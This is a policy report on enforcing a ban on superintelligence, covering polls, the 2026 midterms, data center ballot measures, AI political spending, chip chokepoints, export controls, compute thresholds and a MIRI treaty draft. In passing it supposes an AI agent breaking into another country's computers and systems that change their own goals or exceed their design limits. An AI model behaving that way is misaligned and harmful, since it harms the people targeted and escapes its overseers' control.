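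| Public First | Over 2,000 people in each country, 13–15 September 2026 | Pause, because AI is already advanced enough, or continue, because stronger models could bring great benefits | 45–51% for a pause, 31–40% for continuing |
| YouGov | 1,118 Americans, September 2023 | Whether regulation should actively prevent superintelligence | 63% agreed |

Words in quotation marks are the pollsters' own, and the rest is paraphrase. Support for restraint was lowest in the Public First poll, which also gave people a reason to continue. Differences between the samples could explain part of the gap, but within that poll the same group also gave conflicting answers. Among 2024 Trump voters, 44 percent preferred a pause and 40 percent preferred to continue. Yet almost half of these voters said the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI, even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

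Public support also depends on how much AI a poll proposes to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 American adults from 16 to 18 September, in which very few people wanted to stop AI completely. Most thought the country needed AI to compete and had to develop it faster than China. People can hold these views and still support the Sanders bill, because a ban on superintelligence would leave most AI legal. But campaigners citing the 68 percent and industry lobbyists citing the CBS poll can both claim public support.

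Questions about extinction are just as sensitive. In an October Ipsos poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33 percent of Americans saw a high risk that AI would cause human extinction. In the Public First poll, between 55 and 65 percent of people in each country called extinction almost certain, a substantial risk or a moderate risk. The Public First figures are higher at least partly because they include people who chose "moderate".

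The polls are good evidence that a politician could vote to slow AI without offending most people. They are much weaker evidence that voters have considered the downsides of a ban, or would still support one after a year of advertisements against it.

### How much AI mattered in November

On 3 November 2026, Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate. According to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*, 56 percent of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress.

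A voter can call many issues a major factor, so this doesn't show how AI ranked against the others. The AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 people, described in Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026), is more useful. About four in ten voters named the economy as the top issue facing the country, and roughly three in ten named the state of democracy. About half said corruption and the cost of living were crucial to their vote, and fewer said the same of AI data centers. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports similar results from a survey before the election, in which the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI.

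CBS News (2026) attributes the Democrats' midterm victory mainly to inflation, the economy and dislike of Trump. AI may also have contributed. In The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), researchers describe their August survey of 1,000 American adults. Among those who opposed data centers in their communities, 48 percent planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25 percent for the Republican. Opponents were still more likely to favour Democrats after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and background.

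That is only a correlation, and the causation could run the other way. Someone who is angry with Trump may come to dislike data centers because he promotes them. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans also opposed a data center in their area but still voted predominantly for Republican candidates. In the AP poll, voters were split on which party would handle AI better, which would be surprising if AI had won the election for Democrats.

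Ohio is the most plausible exception. The Democrat Sherrod Brown built his Senate campaign around data centers and called his opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". Trump had carried the state three times, but Brown won by 50 percent to 45.1, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). It was a good year for Democrats, though, and nobody knows how Brown would have done without the issue.

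### What the local votes restricted

Many towns also voted directly on data centers. By one common count, 45 measures were on the ballot and 33 restrictive ones passed. Engadget took these figures from a tracking website, Data Centers on the Ballot, early on the morning after the election, before counting had finished. Of the other 12 measures, six restrictive ones were on course to pass, one had failed, and five were in places that had not reported any votes.

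National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) gives a later count of 41 local measures in ten states, with voters favouring limits in 40. This is the better figure for 3 November because it includes every result. Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026) cites a Ballotpedia total of at least 50 measures, but that covers the whole year. Analysts can also reasonably disagree about what to count. For example, Wilmington, Ohio, had four separate zoning questions, and some lists include votes to remove local officials.

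Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand residents, was the only place to vote against limits. Its measure would have required public hearings before the town approved large industrial projects.

The successful measures varied widely. More than three-quarters of voters in the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard supported outright bans. Many measures only restricted facilities that would use more than 25 megawatts of power, or paused approvals for a period such as 180 days. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities with ballot* reports that voters in Piqua, Ohio, approved a ban and removed three city commissioners, including the mayor, who had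 approved a Meta project. Other local politicians have probably noticed that result.

The ballot measures will have less immediate effect than the vote margins suggest. Ohio has more than 200 data center projects planned or under construction, and most of those with permits will go ahead, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). National Law Review says existing data centers may become more valuable because new ones will be harder to build. Some of the companies that voters wanted to restrain could therefore profit from the limits.

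Few of the objections were about AI itself. When researchers writing in The Conversation asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility bills, while 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. Angela Huffman, who organised opposition in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, told reporters she doesn't oppose AI in general. But the two kinds of concern overlap, and CBS found that voters who think AI does more harm than good tend to oppose data centers nearby.

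A company could answer many of these complaints by paying for its own power plant and building far from houses, but that would not reassure people who fear superintelligence. The 40 victories therefore don't show that voters want to limit AI research, although politicians may present them that way. The day after the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* cautioned that concerns about electricity bills and noise were driving much of the backlash. Worried neighbours and people who want a ban could form a large alliance, but companies could split it by addressing the neighbours' complaints first.

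### What the political committees bought

Two networks did most of the AI-focused political spending. Both used super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light federal rules instead of differing state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter oversight. Its affiliate Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

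NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reported soon after the election that Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million and that 41 of its 48 congressional candidates had won, with two races still undecided. Public First had spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates had won.

These success rates, 85 and 59 percent, are weak evidence of which network had more influence, because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats. If a candidate had a 95 percent chance of winning without the money and 96 percent with it, the donors' power over the result would be 0.01 by Dahl's subtraction.

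The most famous contest was a June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law, and Public First spent $15 million to help him. Bores lost despite the larger sum spent on his side, and he might have lost even if neither group had spent anything.

Both networks were more cautious in the general election. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites a late-October analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two had put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. One of their rare large bets was on Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican who lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points. Committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing her, according to UA.News' *Two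 AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Leading the Future also backed losing House candidates in Montana and North Carolina.

Much larger spending also failed. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that Elon Musk spent about $224 million on Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races. His interests go well beyond AI, so this wasn't simply AI money. An advocacy group claims in Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) that technology companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns against data centers by about 100 to 1. If that is even roughly right, money had little effect on those votes.

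Even a winning candidate may not do what a donor hopes. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida. He then supported the kind of state AI rules that its donors oppose. Voters also may not know what they are endorsing. Gold describes an advertisement the network ran for a Texas candidate, which called him a Trump conservative and never mentioned AI.

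The spending could still have an effect that election results wouldn't show. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports that Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, thinks Leading the Future wanted to frighten politicians away from AI safety. A state legislator might drop a bill to avoid being targeted as Bores was, which would be agenda power. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, told NDTV Profit's source that members of Congress now fear voters more than the industry's money. Both could be right, because voters are watching data centers more closely than the wording of AI bills.

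Companies also lobby between elections. Meta reported spending about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, on AI and many other subjects. Such reports list the subjects lobbyists discussed but don't show what they achieved. On Culpepper's theory, this quieter lobbying should matter more than the advertisements.

His 2021 article also suggests why the split between Anthropic and Leading the Future's donors could matter. When businesses disagree, they find it harder to dominate news coverage, and a government can play them off against one another. That could help a law on safety testing, but it would help a ban much less, because both networks promote AI and disagree only about how to regulate it. OpenAI's staff may have restrained the industry's spending more directly. Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future after many of them objected.

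### How anger becomes law

Culpepper and Taeku Lee have studied why some corporate scandals lead to new laws and others don't. In an interview with Matt Grossmann, *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?* (2026), they explain that a scandal gives politicians a reason to act, but somebody must have a proposal ready and keep fighting for it.

Alastair Mactaggart, a California property developer, used ballot measures to push for stronger privacy law. He was trying to put a privacy law to a public vote when, in 2018, news broke that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. His measure then looked certain to pass. California's legislators quickly passed their own law instead, partly because it would be easier to amend than one passed by voters. Technology companies immediately tried to weaken it. In 2020 Mactaggart therefore put a new law to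 voters, which legislators could strengthen but not weaken, and about 56 percent approved it. The companies responded by promoting milder laws in other states.

A scandal is less useful when people disagree about its cause. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, Democrats and Republicans agreed that its founder was guilty of fraud. But left-leaning news outlets blamed weak regulation, while conservative ones blamed the founder's dishonesty, and their audiences tended to agree with them. An AI disaster could divide Americans in the same way, with some blaming one reckless company and others blaming the lack of a law.

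A governor's veto can also block a bill that public pressure has helped through the legislature. In 2026 Maine's legislature voted to pause data center construction until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill, MultiState reports. Voters in some states can avoid a veto by changing the law themselves. The campaign group Conserve Ohio hopes to hold a vote in 2027 on a constitutional amendment that would prohibit data centers above 25 megawatts. Officials could enforce it by refusing permits, though only in Ohio.

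The United States has no national referendum, so a federal ban on superintelligence has to get through Congress and past the president. Sanders and Casar have a proposal ready but lack the votes to pass it. Democrats will, however, gain the power to investigate in January, and Senator Ed Markey has already promised technology executives many subpoenas.

Subpoenas have helped to pass a law before. In 2010 a Senate committee under Carl Levin obtained about two million emails from Goldman Sachs, including some in which employees disparaged investments they were selling to clients. Republicans had been blocking the Dodd-Frank financial reform bill, but they gave up within days of Levin's hearings because none of them wanted to defend Goldman Sachs on television. However, the bill was already before the Senate, and President Obama wanted to sign it. Congress loosened the law for some smaller banks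 in 2018.

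## Control over chips and data centers

Nobody can test a half-trained system for superintelligence, so officials enforcing a ban would have to look for the chips used to train it. A handful of companies make these chips, and each is subject to the laws of at least one government. Whoever controls the supply might therefore be able to stop a developer without its consent, even in another country.

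### How a chokepoint works

A chokepoint is a stage in a supply chain with so few suppliers that whoever controls it can cut others off. The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) explained how governments use chokepoints against one another, which they called "weaponized interdependence". Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines it as a condition in which someone can exploit a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others.

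Companies usually create these positions without meaning to. Banks join the payment network that other banks already use, and manufacturers get better at making a difficult product as they make more of it, so business concentrates in a few places that Farrell and Newman call hubs. A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or cut off other countries' access (the chokepoint effect). Cutting off access goes further than refusing to trade with a country, because it also interrupts that country's dealings with everyone else.

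A government can use a hub as a chokepoint only if the hub is hard for others to avoid and falls under the government's jurisdiction. The government also needs laws and agencies that can order companies to cut off someone's access. If it shares control of the hub with allies, they have to agree.

Farrell and Newman compared two networks to show why these conditions matter. Banks send payment instructions through SWIFT, a company based in Belgium, and in 2012 the United States and its European allies together got SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks. The US government could also make American internet companies hand over information, but it had no institutions for removing another country from the internet.

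Earlier scholars such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected these imbalances to shrink as other suppliers entered the market. Farrell and Newman think the hubs persist in the short to medium term but allow that networks may change later. Both views could be right about chips. If so, a ban that relied on a chokepoint would work only until rivals found substitutes.

### Why chips are easier to control than software

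Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or talented people because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and has a concentrated supply chain.

Large clusters of chips are detectable because they fill industrial buildings and use a great deal of power. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, for example, draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Peter Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute writes in *The Closing Window* that relatively few large data centers hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power. (He is not the Barnett who co-wrote the Mechanize essay.) Satellite pictures can't show what the chips are doing, though, and someone could hide a data center underground or inside another industrial site.

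Compute is excludable because a chip is a physical object that its owner can unplug. Two companies also can't both use a chip's full capacity at once. A trained model is much harder to withhold. According to Barnett, the largest publicly downloadable models are about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. By contrast, Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that around 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were stuck in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter mainland China.

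Officials can also count chips and measure their speed, while no comparable measure exists for a research team's skill. American export rules rate each chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies its speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800. A rule from November 2026 sets a limit of 12,000,000, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates to about 750 H100 or H200 chips.

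### Along the supply chain

The supply chain begins in the Netherlands with ASML, which makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. TSMC in Taiwan uses them to make roughly 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processors from sitting idle. Nvidia designs most of the processors, and cloud companies install them and rent them out.

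| Step | Main suppliers | Who has jurisdiction | What they could stop alone | How soon it would matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML, the only commercial maker of EUV machines | Netherlands | New machines, and repairs to old ones | Months for repairs, years for new machines |
| Fabrication | TSMC, about 90% of the most advanced AI chips | Taiwan | Most new AI chips | Within months |
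| Memory | SK Hynix (over half the market in 2025), Samsung and Micron | South Korea for the first two, the US for Micron | South Korea could stop most of the supply | Months, once stocks ran out |
| Design | Nvidia, over 90% of data center graphics chips around 2023, but less of the market if Google's and Amazon's own chips count | United States | Exports, and domestic sales if Congress agreed | Weeks for new orders; no effect on installed chips |
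| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft and Google, about 60% of the general cloud market in 2025 | United States | Rentals to foreign customers, and to Americans if Congress agreed | Hours or days |
| Electricity | Many local utilities and private generators | Mostly states and local regulators in the US | New connections, and sometimes supply | Years for refused connections, at once for a disconnection |

Restrictions on the supply-chain steps with the fewest suppliers tend to take the longest to affect a training run. If the Netherlands stopped ASML's exports, existing chips would keep working, and TSMC could keep using the ASML machines it already has until they needed parts. A cloud company could lock out a customer within minutes, but the customer might switch to another provider.

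The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship an EUV machine to China, partly because of American pressure. Chinese factories have struggled to make advanced chips in large numbers without one. But Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine, which had not yet produced a working chip.

The United States also claims authority over chips made abroad with American tools or software. In 2020 it used this authority against the Chinese company Huawei, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei within four months. Huawei's phone sales collapsed, but within a few years it found partial substitutes. In 2023 it released a phone with an advanced chip made in China, and in 2024 researchers found TSMC silicon inside one of its AI processors, apparently ordered through another customer.

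Local officials can delay a data center by withholding electricity, though electricity has too many suppliers to be a chokepoint in Farrell and Newman's sense. In August 2026 Texas paused the grid approvals that new data centers need before they can connect. Such a pause leaves existing data centers connected, and companies can respond by building in another state or installing their own gas turbines. A 2025 Texas law also lets the grid operator cut electricity to the largest new users in an emergency, but that authority exists to protect the grid, not to stop a training run.

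The 25-megawatt limit in many of November's local ballot measures is also high enough that a data center could run nearly 20,000 H100 chips without reaching it, not counting the power used for cooling.

### Four years of export controls

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded by designing chips just within the limits, including the H800. The United States had banned exports of the H800 to China too by December 2024, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that it said it had trained on 2,048 H800s. The model compared well with leading American ones.

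The policy changed quickly for Nvidia's next chip for China, the weaker H20, which the Trump administration blocked in April 2025 and allowed again that summer. In December Trump also approved the much more powerful H200, for a 25 percent government fee instead of the 15 percent discussed in August, according to Evertiq's *Trump approves limited Nvidia H200 AI chip exports to China* (2025). Nvidia could ship China no more than half as many as it sold to American customers for domestic use, Financial Express reports, and independent laboratories in the United States had to test the chips first.

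Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for these sales for months, arguing that keeping American chips out of China could help Chinese competitors. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* takes the H200 decision as a sign of Huang's strong personal relationship with Trump. But Trump never approved the more advanced Blackwell chips that Nvidia also wanted to sell. Officials also had their own reason to allow the H200. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* says they seem to have concluded that it could slow China's drive for independence without giving up the American lead. It is therefore hard to say how likely the approval would have been without Huang, as Dahl's subtraction requires.

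Huang left his post in November 2026 amid a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy, though Beijing denied trying to spy on him. The administration tightened the rules within days. The timing suggests that his influence had mattered, but the administration also faced other pressures. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions predictions that Congress would scrutinize the administration's chip policy.

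The Chinese government was a bigger obstacle to sales of Nvidia's H200 chips than the US government. By May 2026 the US had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but none had received any because Chinese officials had discouraged the purchases (Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026)). Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI chips* adds that the Chinese government wanted companies to use domestic chips and reportedly worried that chips routed through the United States might contain hidden vulnerabilities.

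Several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s, according to Financial Express, before Nvidia announced in November that it had stopped shipping them. Nvidia once had about 95 percent of China's market for advanced chips. Chinese companies now buy far fewer Nvidia chips, so the US government has less leverage over them.

China also controls materials that American manufacturers need. It dominates the processing of rare earths, metals used in motors, magnets and many weapons. It also banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but later suspended the ban. The suspension was due to expire in late November 2026, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry promised unspecified countermeasures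 against the new American chip rules. If the United States cut off China's chips to enforce an AI ban, it would have to expect retaliation against its own factories.

### Chips that China could rent or smuggle

Chinese companies could use American chips without importing them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as data centers there rented computing power to Chinese customers. A 2023 American rule banned exports "for an entity" headquartered in China but did not expressly cover rentals.

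The AI Diffusion Rule would have sorted countries into tiers with different access to American chips, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it. Nothing replaced it for about a year and a half. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, formally rescinded the rule and issued a replacement. According to BIS (2026), the new rule is meant to stop companies from getting around restrictions by using data centers in third countries.

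Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will give a Chinese company access to more than 12,000,000 TPP (total processing performance). The limit also applies to companies from other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. Chips already installed abroad can be covered if their owner starts renting them to such a customer, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too. American companies' own data centers there are exempt if the companies send monthly reports (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

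The new rule may be vulnerable in court because BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power fell outside its rules, and had supported a bill that would have given it more authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also suggests that the administration was divided, because BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed it to act. Farrell and Newman's condition about domestic institutions is only partly met, because Washington has an agency that can cut off foreign customers but no settled law that covers rented chips.

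Smugglers also moved chips into China, usually through companies in other countries. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China this way in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle estimate. The range is wide because there are no public records of smuggled sales.

### How many chips a training run needs

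Whether 10,000 smuggled chips matter depends on what someone could do with them. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is roughly what an H100 or H200 achieves during training. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so a run at the 10²⁵ threshold in the Sanders bill requires:

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400) ≈ 290,000 chip-days

That is about 29 days on 10,000 chips. Several Chinese companies legally obtained about 10,000 H200s, and even the lowest estimate of smuggled chips is as high. The export controls may have limited how many large models Chinese companies could train, but they did not keep those companies below this threshold. The largest American runs can use far more chips. Barnett says a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 to train.

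Training methods also improve. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between three and sixty each year. This table shows what would happen to the original run if either rate continued and chips did not improve.

| | Operations needed | Chip-days | Time on 10,000 chips | Chips needed to finish in 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10²⁵ | 290,000 | 29 days | 10,000 |
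| After three years, falling threefold a year | 3.7 × 10²³ | 10,700 | 26 hours | 370 |
| After one year, falling sixtyfold | 1.7 × 10²³ | 4,800 | 12 hours | 167 |

Both of the later runs would be legal under a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and DeepSeek's case suggests that this is already a problem. The company reported about 2.8 million chip-hours (116,000 chip-days) for its 2024 model, which comes to roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations by the same arithmetic. The reported figure excludes earlier experiments, but the final run would have been legal under the Sanders threshold.

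Smaller runs are also harder to find. The 370 chips in the table would use less than half a megawatt before cooling, which is not unusual for a commercial building. If inspectors could reliably find any cluster of more than 100 chips, they could no longer count on finding the 29-day run after about four years at the slower rate, or less than 14 months at the faster one. A developer could escape notice sooner by using fewer chips for longer. Even now, a developer could finish the original run in a little under 13 months with 750 chips, about the number a Chinese company can rent from one data center under the November rule.

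Nobody knows which rate is more accurate, and the faster one may not last. Researchers also need chips to test new methods, so controlling chips might slow the improvement. Barnett still thinks governments would probably also have to restrict some AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months. Those restrictions would be much harder to enforce, because a researcher can develop an idea with a few colleagues and a small number of chips.

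### What chip control could enforce, and for how long

The United States could use its control over chips to quickly enforce a ban on large training runs within its borders. If Congress passed the ban, officials could order the operators of the largest data centers to stop a run the same day, and disconnect a center that refused. They would not need a chokepoint, because the companies and most of their chips are already under American law.

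The United States and its allies could greatly reduce another country's supply of advanced chips, probably within months. They could not take back the chips it already had, which can run for years, or stop it from making its own. A cutoff would therefore hurt a developer that needed a much larger cluster more than one that was improving its methods on existing chips. It might delay superintelligence by several years if it took place before anyone knew how to build it, but it might achieve nothing if a rival already had enough chips.

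Chip controls would also do little about a dangerous model that someone had already trained. Barnett notes that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, so officials would have to watch a very large number of owners with only a few chips each.

On the figures above, governments might be able to enforce a cap on training runs for about four years if methods improve slowly, but for only about one if they improve very fast. Lawmakers could extend that period by lowering the threshold each year, but they would catch more ordinary research each time. Better records of where chips go would also help. Barnett thinks tracking new chips as they leave the factory is much easier than finding old ones after their owners have resold them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks sophisticated checks built into chips would take a few years to develop and install widely. Governments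 could start a register of new chips before deciding on any ban, but it would miss the chips that smugglers have already sold.

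## Enforcing a ban between states

Chip controls could hold back a country that depends on imports, but they don't give one government authority over another. To stop superintelligence everywhere, states would have to agree on a ban and then make each other keep to it. The argument that they could do this has four premises:

1. The United States and China both come to prefer a ban to racing.
2. Each can verify that the other is keeping to it.
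3. Somebody can make a violator stop in time.
4. Every other state either complies or lacks the means to matter.

A ban needs all four premises to be true. If each independently had an even chance, the ban would have about a 6 percent chance of working. That is probably too low, because two governments that badly wanted a ban would accept more intrusive inspections and put more pressure on everyone else. If there were a 30 percent chance that both came to want a ban, and each of the other three premises then had an 80 percent chance, the ban would have about a 15 percent chance of working. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much depends on what Washington and Beijing want.

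### Where the American and Chinese governments stand

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. After Xi Jinping's state visit later that month, both sides announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government called it an "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

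The incident channel could be useful, but it needs laws that don't yet exist. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on which incidents to tell each other about. He thinks one likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent in one country breaking into computers in the other. The channel would help after something has gone wrong, but it wouldn't limit what anyone builds.

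Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed a human should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI.

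No written statement from the meeting mentions that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's foreign ministry spoke only of keeping AI under human control, and neither side has published rules or a way to check them (volny.centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower promise that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

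The governments set the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, and Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may already be close to as much as the relationship allows. He says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Both sides therefore think they could win, which makes a ban harder to agree on.

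Neither the American nor the Chinese government has shown any interest in a ban. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", and Bessent called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. In early December, senior Chinese experts at a forum in Hong Kong rejected new appeals from Dario Amodei and Sam Altman to slow AI development, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national AI advisory committee, said that development came before everything else. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, preferred the civil aviation model, with safety standards and compulsory incident reports.

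Gao's one exception was that he would restrict systems that might exceed the limits of their design or change their own goals. A ban on superintelligence is meant to prevent some of the same things, so a Chinese official could support a narrow ban without giving up on AI in general.

Governments have changed their minds about dangerous technology before, often after a scare. The United States and the Soviet Union had been arguing about a nuclear test ban for years when the Cuban Missile Crisis brought them close to war in 1962. The next summer they set up a hotline and signed a treaty that ended their tests in the atmosphere. But even after such a scare, an American president would need 67 senators to approve a formal treaty, and a later president could withdraw from it.

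### The MIRI draft agreement

Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Peter Barnett, have written the most detailed plan for a ban. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe an agreement that would work like this:

1. The United States and China lead a coalition and form the Executive Council that governs it. Any state can join the coalition, and powerful ones might later join the council. The council stays small so that it can change the rules quickly.
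2. Members prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither.
3. Intelligence and police agencies locate existing chips, and the coalition tracks new ones from the factory. Nobody may keep more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility.
4. Inspectors check whether the chips are running existing models, which stays lawful, or training new ones. At first they have continuous physical access. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might do some of the work.
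5. Members outlaw research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Narrow uses of AI, such as self-driving cars, stay lawful.
6. Countries that stay out cannot buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. Anyone who works towards superintelligence faces diplomatic pressure, then sanctions, and then whatever else members choose to do to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project.

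These limits are strict. The upper one is a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders bill, and DeepSeek's R1 model, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, was already over it in early 2025. People could keep using R1, but nobody could train another model on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

The limit of 16 chips makes more sense alongside the training thresholds. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, as in the earlier calculation, this is how long different runs would take:

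| Size of run (operations) | Status under the agreement | Time on 16 chips | Time on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Above this, needs approval | 18 days | 4 minutes |
| 10²⁴ | Above this, prohibited | 5 years | 7 hours |
| 10²⁶ | Prohibited | About 500 years | 29 days |

The owner of 16 unmonitored chips would need years to commit a serious violation, while the owner of a large data center could do it in a few hours. The agreement therefore leaves small owners mostly alone and puts inspectors inside the large facilities.

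That arrangement lasts only while training methods stay roughly as they are. At the slower rate of improvement mentioned earlier, threefold a year, 16 chips could do after three years what 432 can do today. A single invention can also produce about two years of improvement at once. Scher and colleagues cite a study that credits the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with a 7.2-fold reduction in the computing power needed. They would therefore restrict research as well as chips, though they call such restrictions "normally a bad idea".

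The ban would last until researchers had a several-year record of solving problems in AI alignment, which means making AI systems reliably do what people intend. That could take decades. Scher and colleagues would start with smaller steps, such as sharing information, and build up to the full agreement.

They acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist and that under the agreement the United States would lose its lead, people would be deprived of useful AI, and governments would gain powers that an authoritarian could abuse. They also worry that if the chips stay in place, a country that broke the agreement could start training almost at once. Destroying the chips would give everyone else perhaps a decade to respond, but would also end most of the uses of AI that they want to protect. If researchers find a way to build superintelligence with far less computing power, most of the inspections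 would become irrelevant.

### What each side could verify

Rival powers have let each other's inspectors in before. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each then stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. The two countries trusted each other no more than the United States and China do now. Scher and colleagues want a similar arrangement for data centers.

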